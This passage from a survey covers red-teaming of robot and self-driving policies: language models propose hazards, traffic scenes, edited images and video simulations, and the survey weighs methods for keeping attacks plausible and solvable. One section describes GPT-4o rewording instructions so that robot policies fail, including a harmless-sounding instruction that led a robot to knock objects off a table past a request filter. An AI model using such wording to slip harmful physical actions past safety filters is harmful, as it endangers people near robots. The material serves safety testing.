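A numerical search can only vary quantities that somebody has turned into parameters. A red team that sets the throttle and brakes of nearby cars will never find out that a household robot might close a laptop on a pair of scissors, because none of its parameters describes scissors. People can think of such hazards, and so can models trained on large amounts of text, images or video. They are less good at finding the exact speed and timing that cause a crash, so some of the systems below use a model to suggest the hazard and a numerical search to find the speed and timing.

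### People and robots questioning a task model

The exercise that Sheetz and colleagues ran starts from a deliberately small model M = (S, A), where S is the set of states the robot can represent and A is the set of actions it can take. Each pass through the model has three stages. First, the software lists possible transitions (s, a, s′), in which action a changes state s into state s′, and the blue team decides which to allow, prevent or prepare for. Next, the software lists what each action requires beforehand and guarantees afterwards, such as an empty gripper before a grasp and a held object after it. Finally, the scripted chatbot asks open questions, such as whether independent records of failures exist for this kind of work. The blue team answers by adding states and actions, so the robot can plan around hazards that were missing from the first model.

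ChatGPT made many suggestions but often had trouble turning them into usable changes, so one of the researchers worked with it and narrowed them to between two and five per stage. The researchers then gave the planning models to a standard planning program, with 400 tasks in eight settings. Each task began with random failures drawn from outside documentation, such as NASA's list of spaceflight hazards. The planner succeeded in 350 tasks, including all 50 in household repairs but only 32 of 50 in a fictional nuclear attack. The plans succeeded only in the models, so they could still be unsafe in a real kitchen.

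In tests with real robots, a robot in a mock lunar habitat responded properly to the hazard in all seven trials, and a humanoid did so in three of five. The humanoid failed twice because its detector relied on colour and missed hazards when the lighting changed. Even when questioning a task model adds a hazard to the list, the robot still has to recognise it.

### Language models that write instructions

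Many newer robots take written or spoken instructions, which gives the red team another thing to vary. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, looked for a set of instructions c₁ to c_N that minimises

Σ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

R is the policy's success rate on one instruction, and Div measures how much the instructions differ. Every instruction must describe a task that the robot has learned and can do in the current scene. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, a picture of the scene and a short task name such as "open drawer". GPT-4o wrote a batch of instructions, and the simulator ran the policy on each. The failures went into the next prompt as examples.

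| Policy and test | Success with original instructions | Success with GPT-4o's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, CALVIN tasks | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser, RLBench tasks | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, picking up a Coke can | 76% | 31% |

OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It has about 7 billion parameters, compared with 3D-Diffuser's 200 million, but still failed on most of the new wordings. Performance on RLBench probably fell so sharply because that benchmark's training instructions come from templates and have little of the variety of human speech. On CALVIN, 3D-Diffuser never opened the drawer when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of a second policy, GR-1, so the two policies share at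 least some of the weaknesses that these instructions exploit.

A robot that leaves a drawer shut does no harm, but Karnik and colleagues also ran a separate test in which they counted an episode as unsafe if something fell off the table. 3D-Diffuser knocked objects down when GPT-4o's instructions were to do so, and also after an instruction to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would let the second instruction through. The researchers showed four such episodes and gave no rate, so the test shows that harmless wording can precede harm but not how often it does.

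### Language models that write traffic scenes

A traffic scenario must be written as a program before a simulator can run it. Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), in *ChatScene*, found that language models asked for the whole program often wrote code that would not compile or called functions that did not exist. They instead used GPT-4 to help build a library of short code fragments, which they corrected by hand. Given a description such as "the car in front brakes suddenly", ChatScene retrieves the closest fragments for the other driver's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions, and joins them. The fragments specify ranges for speeds and distances instead of fixed values. After every ten runs, a numerical search narrows each range to one standard deviation either side of the average of the values that caused collisions, much as the cross-entropy method does.

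Across eight traffic situations and three driving policies, 83% of ChatScene's scenes ended in a collision, compared with 68% for the best of four earlier generators. The researchers kept only the hardest two of every 50 simulations. They also fine-tuned one policy on ChatScene's scenes from eight routes and tested it on two others, where its collision rate fell from 56% to 4%. Training on the best rival generator's scenes lowered it to 14%. Both of these final rates are probably a little too low, because the researchers reported the best of several saved versions of each policy.

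*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded traffic at urban junctions instead of a model's general knowledge. Rules pick out risky encounters from the recordings. The language model DeepSeek-V3 receives the encounters most similar to the user's request and writes a new scene as code, then compares the scene with the request and corrects any mismatch. The system repeats this several times and keeps the version that agrees best with the others. In a test on only six scenes, the full procedure averaged 80 on a scale that combines faithfulness to the request with whether the code runs, against 65 without the comparison and the choice among versions.

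PCASim then trains an adversarial driver in each scene, freezes it, and trains the tested car against it:

| Manoeuvre | Collisions before training | Collisions after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% | 3 | 7 |
| Lane change | 57.1% | 24.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% | 4 | 8 |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% | 2 | 8 |

Timeouts more than doubled overall, from 12 to 29, although the paper describes the counts as stable. The car may therefore have avoided some collisions by waiting until time ran out. The simulator also simplifies vehicle motion and lacks realistic cameras or other sensors, so it would not reveal a hazard that depends on a pedestrian's dark coat or a wet road.

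Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, object that systems like ChatScene write scenes without knowing why the tested policy fails. Two collisions can get the same score even though one policy ignored the other car and another saw it but braked too late. SPHINX therefore examines the policy before it writes anything. For each video frame it computes three numbers:

- Γ, the share of the image evidence behind the decision that lies outside the road, vehicles and other relevant regions
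- U, the spread of the policy's outputs when the same frame goes through the network several times with small random changes
- Δ, the jump in steering, throttle and braking since the previous frame

SPHINX uses a weighted sum of the three to pick out suspicious moments. A vision-language model processes the frames around each moment, labels the driving reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and describes the apparent cause. A language model then plans a scenario around that cause. In one case, the policy kept the throttle open while a wrong-way car approached, then braked hard at the last moment. SPHINX then generated scenes at the same junction in which the policy's car had to slow down early.

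The researchers checked whether the highlighted image regions actually influenced the policy by hiding them in a 13-frame sequence. The steering changed clearly, and hiding the same number of random patches left it almost unchanged. This supports the diagnosis for one manoeuvre, though 13 frames are few. They then retrained four driving policies on scenes from each generator, including LLM-Attacker, an earlier system built from several language models, and measured how many test scenarios each policy completed without an infraction:

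| Policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The test set pooled critical scenarios from all the generators, including SPHINX. That probably favours SPHINX, but it alone is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points on every policy. A fairer test would use scenarios from a generator that none of the policies had trained on.

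### Steering a traffic model towards danger

A language model can ask for an aggressive cut-in, but somebody still has to work out how the other car moves. A *diffusion model* of traffic can supply that movement. It learns from recorded driving to turn random noise into plausible paths for a group of vehicles by removing a little noise at a time. To produce a dangerous scene, the red team adds a small push at each of the later steps. The aim is to draw paths x with probability

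p(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(−βE(x))

Here q(x) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, E(x) is an *energy* that is low for the dangerous behaviour the red team wants, and β sets how strongly the weighting favours low energy. Suppose β is 2, staying in lane has q = 0.5 and E = 3, and a cut-in has q = 0.01 and E = 0. Their weights are about 0.0012 and 0.01, so the cut-in goes from fifty times less likely than staying in lane to eight times more likely. An instantaneous jump sideways might also have an energy of 0, but if its q is one in a billion, it remains extremely unlikely.

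Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained such a model on nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,500 hours of human driving. For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared sideways distance between the adversary and the centre of the tested car's lane. For braking, it penalises the adversary for travelling further than a gradually slowing car would. The adversary replans at every moment of the simulation, so it responds to the tested car's actions.

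Pal and colleagues tested two planners in 25 scenes that combined a cut-in with braking. Their own planner scored higher in ordinary traffic, 84.7 against 80.5, but fell to 54.0 with the adversary present, while the older one fell to 67.3. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 4% to 26% for the new planner and to 23% for the old one, and the gap between 26% and 23% amounts to less than one scene. Both planners relied on braking and did not try to steer around the adversary. Pal and colleagues chose the scenes by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias. The ranking of the two planners is therefore tentative, but the evidence that both do much worse with the adversary present is stronger.

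### Editing what the robot's camera sees

A change in lighting can affect a camera-guided robot arm as much as another driver affects a car. Building an accurate visual simulator for a new workplace can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, which avoids this by editing photographs the robot has already taken. It predicts how much each change would reduce the policy's performance, without running the robot in the changed conditions.

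The red team first writes a list of changes, such as "add a person close to the table". Google's image generator Imagen 3 makes four edited versions of each photograph. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picks the version that best matches the requested change or discards all four.

The prediction uses the policy's *embedding* of an image, a list of numbers that the network computes before it outputs a movement. RoboART finds the training embeddings most similar to the embedding of an edited image. The anomaly score s is the average distance to these neighbours, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. An image can look odd to a person and still have a low score if its embedding is close to those of training images.

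A threshold τ turns these scores into a predicted success rate. If the policy succeeds in 65% of nominal trials, RoboART sets τ so that about 35% of ordinary images it has not trained on score above it. For each change f,

predicted success = 1 − (share of edited images with s > τ)

If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light scored above τ, the predicted success rate would be 20%. The formula is correct by construction under nominal conditions, but it may not hold under other conditions, and the unusual images may not be the ones on which the robot fails.

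Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm that had learned to grasp objects. They tested two policies, a standard diffusion policy and a hybrid that also used a conventional motion planner, and ran each at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would disrupt one policy more than a person standing nearby would. The new height cut that policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

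The average gap between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the standard one. The paper describes 0.19 as roughly within the noise expected from about 20 trials, which seems generous because chance alone would give an average gap of at most about 0.09. The predicted rankings of the twelve conditions were more useful, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with the real rankings. With real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the gaps were 0.20 and 0.21, so unrealistic editing is unlikely to be the main source of error, although this check used only about 20 photographs per condition.

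The researchers also used the ranking to decide where to collect more data. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations, roughly an hour's worth, in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, a blue background and the changed table height). Fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new data raised success in those conditions by a factor of 2 to 7. Success also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under other lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no data. The comparison was with the policy before fine-tuning, so it does not separate the benefit of choosing the right conditions from the benefit of 300 extra demonstrations. Comparing against a second policy trained on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions would have separated the two.

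RoboART predicts failed grasps, not injuries or damage. It also uses only the first image of each episode, so it can't show what the arm does halfway through, and it misses changes that a camera doesn't capture, such as a heavier object.

### Simulating a whole episode as video

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video model as the simulator. The researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, which normally makes videos from text, on recordings of robots at work. The fine-tuned model takes the current scene and the robot's next movements and generates what four cameras would see. The policy receives those images and chooses its next movements, and this repeats for eight seconds. An image generator adds objects that were never in the room by editing the overhead view, and another version of Veo fills in the other three views.

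For the safety test, the researchers generated pairs of images and requests for a two-armed robot at a table. They left out requests that are dangerous on their face, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because an ordinary filter could reject those without running the robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The scene contains something hazardous to handle, such as a knife or a full glass.
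- Neither the image nor the request is enough to work out what is safe.
- The request leaves open which object to take, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person is close enough to get hurt.

In one surviving scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The simulated gripper reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the instruction was to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The robot closed it without removing them, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way.

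That is good evidence that the video model can reveal real hazards, but it covers only a handful of examples. The study does not report how many scenes the researchers tried or how many predicted hazards turned out to be false. The researchers used props to confirm predictions of harm, but did not test whether scenes that looked safe on video were safe in reality.

The study's more than 1,600 real trials compared eight versions of the policy on five tasks, both in familiar scenes and with new objects, distractions and backgrounds. Veo ranked the policies well and correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt one policy's performance more than a new background would, but it underestimated success rates throughout. These trials measured success at tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl, so they don't establish that Veo can predict which policy would touch a hand.

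### Impossible physics, repeated ideas and shared blind spots

Generated scenes can break the laws of physics in ways that a conventional simulator would not, so a failure in one may not be evidence of a flaw in the policy. In one of Google DeepMind's videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else, and the video model performs worst when the robot touches small objects. RoboART's lighting edits leave the shadows unchanged, and its overhead and wrist images can show the same added object with different shapes. Text instructions can also be physically impossible, such as one in Karnik and colleagues' safety test to move the base of the robot's arm without moving the arm.

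Scenarios from models and people also become repetitive. Sheetz and colleagues ran ten passes on a simulated Mars mission, and the suggestions had begun to repeat by the sixth. Planning success levelled off at about the same point. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had become good enough, but it could equally mean that ChatGPT and one person had no more hazards to suggest. Karnik and colleagues sampled five batches of instructions each time and kept the most varied. This made the wording more varied, but the instructions were hardly more varied in measured meaning than the originals. That is acceptable when every instruction has to describe the same task, but the method will not discover a new kind of hazard by itself.

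Another problem, which is harder to notice, arises when a model grades its own work or another model's. PCASim uses DeepSeek-V3 to check scenes that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, and a vote among its answers will confirm any mistake it makes consistently. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which GPT-4o writes driving scenes and a vision-language model decides which are safety-critical. In the Veo study, Gemini models both edited and filtered the scenes, and the policy under test also came from the Gemini family. A hazard that none of these models recognises never reaches the test. People scored the videos, which guards against wrong verdicts on the remaining scenes but can't recover scenes that the filter removed. A blue team could estimate the loss by having people label a random sample of the rejected scenes.

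## Keeping scenarios plausible and solvable

A red team rewarded only for crashes will often cause ones that the tested car cannot avoid, for example by making another vehicle pull out a metre in front of it.

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) estimated how many of the crashes found by red teams were avoidable. They ran three red teams against the built-in autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, at a speed limit of 60 mph. They called a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. By this test, 24% of the crashes found by ChatScene were avoidable, compared with 31% for a genetic algorithm and 40% for their own system, which uses two language models.

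The test is rough, and Ghazal and colleagues chose its thresholds themselves. It allows no reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out one second before impact, the road was clear a second earlier, so the crash counts as avoidable even though no driver could have known the pedestrian would step out. The sideways threshold can make the opposite error and count an avoidable crash as unavoidable, because a car can often swerve into less than 5 metres of space. Even so, a blue team would have had little to fix in well over half of the crashes in this test.

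### Too close, too far and just far enough

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 7) = 7.5 + 16.1 ≈ 23.6 metres

If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 11 m/s even with perfect braking. At 60 metres, the car could wait almost three seconds before braking, so nearly any policy passes. At 25 metres, the car can stop with 1.4 metres to spare, but reacting a tenth of a second late causes a collision, so this scenario separates good policies from slightly worse ones.

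The 15-metre scenario shows why unavoidable collisions give a policy no useful training signal. With a flat penalty of 1,000 points for any collision, braking and not braking score the same. Braking would remove almost half of the impact energy, so the scenario could still be useful if the reward took severity into account. Under the flat penalty, the policy can reduce its losses only by changing what it does before the pedestrian appears, such as driving very slowly on every street. If unavoidable collisions are far more common in training than on real roads, the policy becomes too cautious.

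Nie, Mei and colleagues found signs of this in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025). They trained driving policies against several red teams and tested them in adversarial traffic. A policy trained against simple rule-based attacks crashed in 33% of tests, compared with 44% for one trained only on replays of recorded traffic. But it also drove about a third slower and completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 62%, so some of the safety gain came from driving less. The comparison does not isolate the effect of unsolvable scenarios, because the attacks were also unrealistic in other ways.

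### Possible, likely and solvable

Solvability and realism are separate properties of a scenario. A scenario is *physically possible* if everything in it obeys the laws of motion, and *likely* if real road users behave that way reasonably often. A truck driving into the back of a stationary queue is possible and does happen, but the last car in the queue cannot avoid the crash. A driver going the wrong way round a distant roundabout is unlikely but easy to avoid. An object appearing from nowhere 60 metres ahead is physically impossible, yet a car could stop for it.

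Fixing one of these problems may therefore not fix the others. Mei and colleagues point out that an attacking car can follow a path that is reasonable for its own driver and still leave the tested car no way to avoid a collision.

### Staying close to real traffic

One way to make attacks more likely is to search within a model of recorded traffic. STRIVE, the system that Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, introduced, summarises each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers z. A neural network turns the lists into paths, using the same simple motion formula as KING to keep them physically possible. The red team adjusts the lists to minimise

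L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv is the squared distance to the tested car, weighted towards the vehicle and moment that are already closest to a collision. L_init keeps the scene near the original recording, and L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road. The plausibility term is

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ)

where N is the number of other vehicles and p(zᵢ) is the probability of vehicle i's behaviour under the traffic model. The weight γᵢ is close to 1 for bystanders but close to 0 for the vehicle about to hit the tested car. Rempe and colleagues needed this exemption because their recordings contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce. As a result, the term keeps the surrounding traffic ordinary but barely constrains the attacker.

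The traffic model still helped. Attackers using it accelerated less on average (0.98 m/s² against 2.00 m/s² without it) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%).

STRIVE checks solvability separately. After finding a crash, it holds the other vehicles close to their paths and searches for a path that would have let the tested car avoid the crash. If the search fails, it discards the scenario. It found such a path for 87% of the crashes of a rule-based planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) goes further and gives the blue team an escape path with each training scene. In one night scene, the tested car escapes by swerving around an almost stationary car.

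A scenario can be solvable in principle but beyond any controller the blue team can currently build. Rempe and colleagues' planner could not change lanes, and most of the head-on and rear collisions occurred whatever settings they tried. This result was useful because it showed that the planner needed a new ability.

Tuning a planner on solvable scenarios can also make its ordinary driving worse. When Rempe and colleagues tuned theirs on a mixture of ordinary and difficult scenes, the collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in difficult scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. They brought the ordinary rate back to 4.6% by giving the planner a second group of settings and a learned detector that switched to it when an accident looked likely. The rate in difficult scenes was then 54.3%.

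### Staying inside the feasible region

STRIVE looks for an escape after the attack is complete. FREA, from Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead estimates during the attack whether an escape still exists. It defines

V(s) = min over π of [ max over t of h(sₜ) ]

The function h is −1 while the tested car keeps a set distance from every other vehicle, and positive when one comes closer. The maximum gives the value of h at the worst moment of a run that starts in state s, and the minimum selects the controller for which that value is lowest. If V(s) ≤ 0, at least one controller can keep the car at a safe distance throughout the run. The set of all such states is the *largest feasible region*.

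In the pedestrian example, for a car that can only brake, the boundary of this region is at the stopping distance, which is 23.6 metres at 15 m/s and 12.1 metres at 10 m/s. Real traffic has no such simple formula, so Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V from simulated runs by several driving programs. Runs by a single program would have shown only the situations that program could escape.

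The attacking vehicle learns from the signal

A = I · A_attack + (1 − I) · A_escape

I is 1 if the tested car is inside the region both now and at the next moment, and 0 otherwise. A_attack rewards effective attacks, and A_escape rewards moves that bring the tested car back towards safety. The attacker therefore learns to push the car towards the edge of the region but not over it.

At junctions in one simulated town, attackers without this constraint caused a crash in 37.5% of runs, compared with 5% for FREA's attackers. In a second town, the figures were 30% and 5.7%. The share of infeasible situations fell only from 36% to 31% in the first town, but from 51% to 27% in the second. A situation can be infeasible without a crash because h also turns positive when vehicles pass too close. Chen and colleagues report that limited data made the estimated region unstable under different training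 settings. They also report that the attackers often broke traffic rules, so FREA does not make the attacks likely in real traffic.

### Regret against a second agent

Another approach needs no map of feasible states. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train a second agent in the same scenarios as the learner. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the red team for the learner's *regret*:

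Regret(φ) = U(second agent, φ) − U(learner, φ)

U is an agent's total score in scenario φ. Suppose the learner in the pedestrian example takes 0.7 seconds to react and the second agent takes 0.5. With invented scores, the results would be:

| Pedestrian appears at | Learner's score | Second agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 25 metres | −1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |
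| 60 metres | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A red team rewarded only for lowering the learner's score gains as much from 15 metres as from 25. If it is rewarded for regret instead, it chooses 25 metres. To reduce noise when estimating regret, PAIRED runs both agents several times and subtracts the learner's average score from the second agent's best score.

Dennis and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The red team applied twisting forces to the robot's joints, and the researchers raised the limit on those forces from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over the first 300 training iterations. After that, a red team that tried to minimise the robot's score drove the score to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. The PAIRED red team kept the task solvable, and the robot trained against it coped better with unfamiliar weights and friction. In a simulated labyrinth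 that neither agent had trained on, a PAIRED agent reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for one trained against the score-minimising red team.

The method depends on the second agent's skill. If both agents fail in a solvable scenario, the regret is zero and the red team has no reason to use that scenario. Calculating true regret requires the best possible controller for every scenario, which is rarely available, so later methods estimate regret from the learner's own scores and predictions. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that navigates by laser rangefinder. Neither reliably identified tasks the robot solved only some of the time, and the robot spent much of its training on tasks it had already mastered.

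Rutherford and colleagues instead rank tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. This value is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when the learner always succeeds or always fails. The ranking excludes unsolvable scenarios without needing a second agent, and training on the top-ranked tasks gave better results than using the regret estimates in all four of their test settings. Its drawback for rare failures is that a scenario the car gets through 99% of the time scores only about 0.01, even if the failures in the other 1% are severe.

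### Training the generator on preferences

The remedies so far constrain or filter a search. Nie and colleagues retrain the generator itself, so that it proposes better attacks from the start. Their system, SAGE, samples several paths for the attacking car and arranges them in pairs, each with a winner τ_w and a loser τ_l. A path that stays on the road always beats one that does not. If both stay on the road, the winner is the path with the better weighted balance of danger and realism. Training then minimises

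L = −log σ( β [ log( G(τ_w) / G₀(τ_w) ) − log( G(τ_l) / G₀(τ_l) ) ] )

G is the probability the generator assigns to a path, and G₀ is that probability before retraining. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the generator may move from its original behaviour. The loss falls as G/G₀ for the winner increases relative to G/G₀ for the loser. This method, *direct preference optimisation*, comes from language model training.

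SAGE requires paths to stay on the road instead of just penalizing them for leaving it, because a path's danger could outweigh a penalty. When the researchers removed this requirement, the generator learned to take shortcuts across off-road areas.

SAGE also lets the user choose how aggressive the attacks should be. The researchers train one generator that favours danger and another that favours realism, with parameters θ_adv and θ_real, and blend them:

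θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_real + λ θ_adv

Against a car that replayed its recorded path, the attack success rate rose from 16% at the most realistic setting to 76% at the most aggressive. An earlier method, closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), reached 95%, but its penalty for crossing road lines was more than eight times as high. SAGE gradually increases λ during training, so the policy is trained on mild attacks first.

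However, the road condition applies to the attacker's path and does not require the tested car to have a way to escape. In AlignADV, Mei and colleagues, whose team overlaps with SAGE's, made such an escape the condition for preferring a scenario.

### AlignADV

AlignADV adds a constraint to the red team's side of the game. The generator looks for a scenario φ′ that minimises J(π, φ′), the current policy's expected score, subject to

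max over π′ ∈ Π of J(π′, φ′) ≥ δ_safe

Each scenario must allow some controller π′ to reach a minimum safe score δ_safe. Nobody can test every controller, so a single rule-based expert is used as a proxy. The expert is given the exact future positions of the surrounding vehicles and predicts its own path with a simple motion formula. If its path intersects another vehicle's, it brakes hard for a threat from the front or side. For a threat from behind, it accelerates if the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

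For each recorded scene, the generator proposes 32 paths for the attacking car, and the expert drives against each one. Solvable paths become winners and unsolvable ones losers, and the generator trains on winner-loser pairs with the same loss as SAGE. If all 32 paths are solvable, the scene is left out. If none are solvable, the winner is the path that lets the expert get further.

Retraining reduced unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks remained about as dangerous, with the average minimum time to collision almost unchanged at 0.58 seconds. The percentages imply a total of about 15,360 paths, which matches 32 for each of the 480 scenes in the whole dataset, so the count probably includes scenes the generator had trained on. The 4% of paths that were unsolvable before retraining may also understate the problem, because the red team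 uses the path most likely to cause a collision, and those paths may be unsolvable more often.

The second part of AlignADV predicts which scenarios the current policy would fail, without running them all. It first records the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard situations, a record Mei and colleagues call a *behavioural fingerprint*. For each scenario, it takes 20 moments from an earlier policy's run and computes what the current policy would do at each. It also collects estimates of how good those actions are, from the current policy's training network and from two expert policies. A neural network combines all of this into a predicted probability of success, p̂.

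The predictor was right in 73% of cases. Among the 10% of cases where it was most confident of a failure, it was right 88.5% of the time. Without the fingerprint, those figures were still 72.8% and 87.4%, so the fingerprint contributed little.

Training then draws each scenario φ with probability

P(φ) = (1 − p̂(φ)) / Σ (1 − p̂)

where the sum runs over the whole library. A scenario with p̂ = 0.2 comes up eight times as often as one with p̂ = 0.9. AlignADV updates the probabilities every 25,000 training steps. The chance of creating a new attack in an episode rises from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training.

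Unlike p(1 − p), this rule gives the most weight to scenarios the policy is certain to fail. It therefore relies on the expert to remove unsolvable scenarios first, because any that remain will come up most often.

Mei and colleagues compared four ways of training the policy. The unconstrained attacks came from CAT. The table gives average crash rates, with the standard deviation across training runs:

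| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| Unconstrained attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| Full method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The policy achieved this while completing more of its routes. In normal traffic, average route completion rose from 73.7% with replay to 75.7% with unconstrained attacks, 77.8% with solvable attacks and 79.3% with the full method. The full method also needed 41% fewer training steps than unconstrained attacks to bring the crash rate below 16%.

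Even the unconstrained attacks improved safety and route completion here, which suggests that a small share of unsolvable scenarios does limited harm. In normal traffic, most of the further improvement came from the sampling rule. Two simpler rules, one based on fixed difficulty scores and one on past results, did no better than random sampling in normal traffic and slightly worse than it in adversarial traffic.

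### One expert, 98 tests and the crashes left out

The test set has only 98 scenarios, so one crash changes a single policy's crash rate by about one percentage point. The gap between unconstrained and solvable attacks in normal traffic is about one crash, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. The full method's advantage over unconstrained attacks is about four crashes, which is more convincing but still needs a larger test. The standard deviations measure only how results vary when the policy is retrained, so they don't show how much results would change with different test scenarios.

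The expert is a bigger weakness, since it both chose the training pairs and graded the retrained generator. The fall from 606 to 20 shows that the generator learned to make scenarios this expert can solve. A better driver might have solved some of the 606, because the expert can brake or accelerate but has no rule for swerving. Each scenario also lasts only nine seconds, so the expert can fail the 85% requirement by stopping safely and running out of time. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with a group of more capable ones.

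The expert's knowledge of the future causes the opposite error. It can brake for a vehicle that is still hidden behind a building, so a scenario may count as solvable when no policy relying on cameras could react in time. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) analyses a similar problem with regret, using two mazes that look identical to the agent but require different turns. No agent can do well in both, so its regret never disappears, and the red team keeps choosing those mazes over others where the agent could still improve. AlignADV's sampling rule could likewise keep choosing scenarios with hidden hazards, because their predicted success rate would stay low. Giving the expert only what the car's sensors can detect would remove this error.

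Excluding unavoidable crashes can also hide a real fault in the policy. A pedestrian who appears at 15 metres is unavoidable for a car travelling at 15 m/s, but a car at 11 m/s could stop in time. If the street was lined with parked vans, the car's mistake was approaching too fast, and a test that starts when the pedestrian appears will discard the scenario and miss that mistake. When Ghazal and colleagues lowered the autopilot's target speed from 60 to 48 mph and searched again, the share of crashes that were avoidable rose from 40% to 80% for their own system and from 24% to 79% for ChatScene, but stayed at 31% for the genetic algorithm.

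*RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains the policy from a slightly earlier point in the scenario. An expert takes over when normal braking can no longer prevent the crash but a new path still could, and the policy learns from what the expert does next. This covers only situations where the danger has already developed. To teach a car to slow down beside the vans, a red team could restart each rejected scenario several seconds earlier and check whether a more cautious approach would have made it solvable. It would also need to include similar streets where nobody steps out, so that the policy learns how much caution is worth the delay.

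## Retraining or repairing the policy

Once the red team has a set of plausible, solvable failures, the blue team has to change the policy so that those scenarios end safely. This is difficult when the policy is a neural network, because the same parameters control its behaviour in every scenario. Training a car to brake sooner for a pedestrian beside a parked van may also make it brake for a shadow there, which may cause a rear-end collision.

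### One revision, step by step

When a car hits a pedestrian who stepped out 25 metres ahead, just far enough away for the car to stop, the blue team first has to find out what went wrong. If the policy has separate parts for seeing and planning, an engineer can rerun the scenario and pass the pedestrian's true position straight to the planner. If the car now stops, the fault is in its vision, and training on more images of half-hidden pedestrians should help, but if it still hits the pedestrian, the fault is in its planning and more images won't fix it. If a single network turns images directly into steering and braking, the engineer can't test seeing and planning separately, and has to change one feature of the scene at a time, such as the light or the pedestrian's coat, to see which change prevents the crash.

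Many systems train on the scenarios where the policy failed without first diagnosing its weaknesses. CurricuVLM is an exception. As *VILTA* (2026) describes it, a vision-language model analyses the driving policy's weaknesses, and the system then picks suitable scenes from an existing collection. VILTA itself uses a vision-language model to create new scenes.

Next, the blue team chooses the training data and decides which parameters may change. Imitation learning requires a correct answer for every failure, such as the path a good driver would have taken. Reinforcement learning requires only the scenario and a reward, but the policy has to find a way to avoid the failure by trial and error. Freezing part of the network, such as the layers that process images, reduces side effects but restricts what training can fix.

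After retraining, the blue team reruns the failures it trained on to check whether the revision worked at all. It also needs to test the policy on new failures of the same kind, because the policy may have memorised the old ones. Finally, it needs to rerun scenarios that the old policy passed, to see what the revision broke.

### Training against fresh attacks

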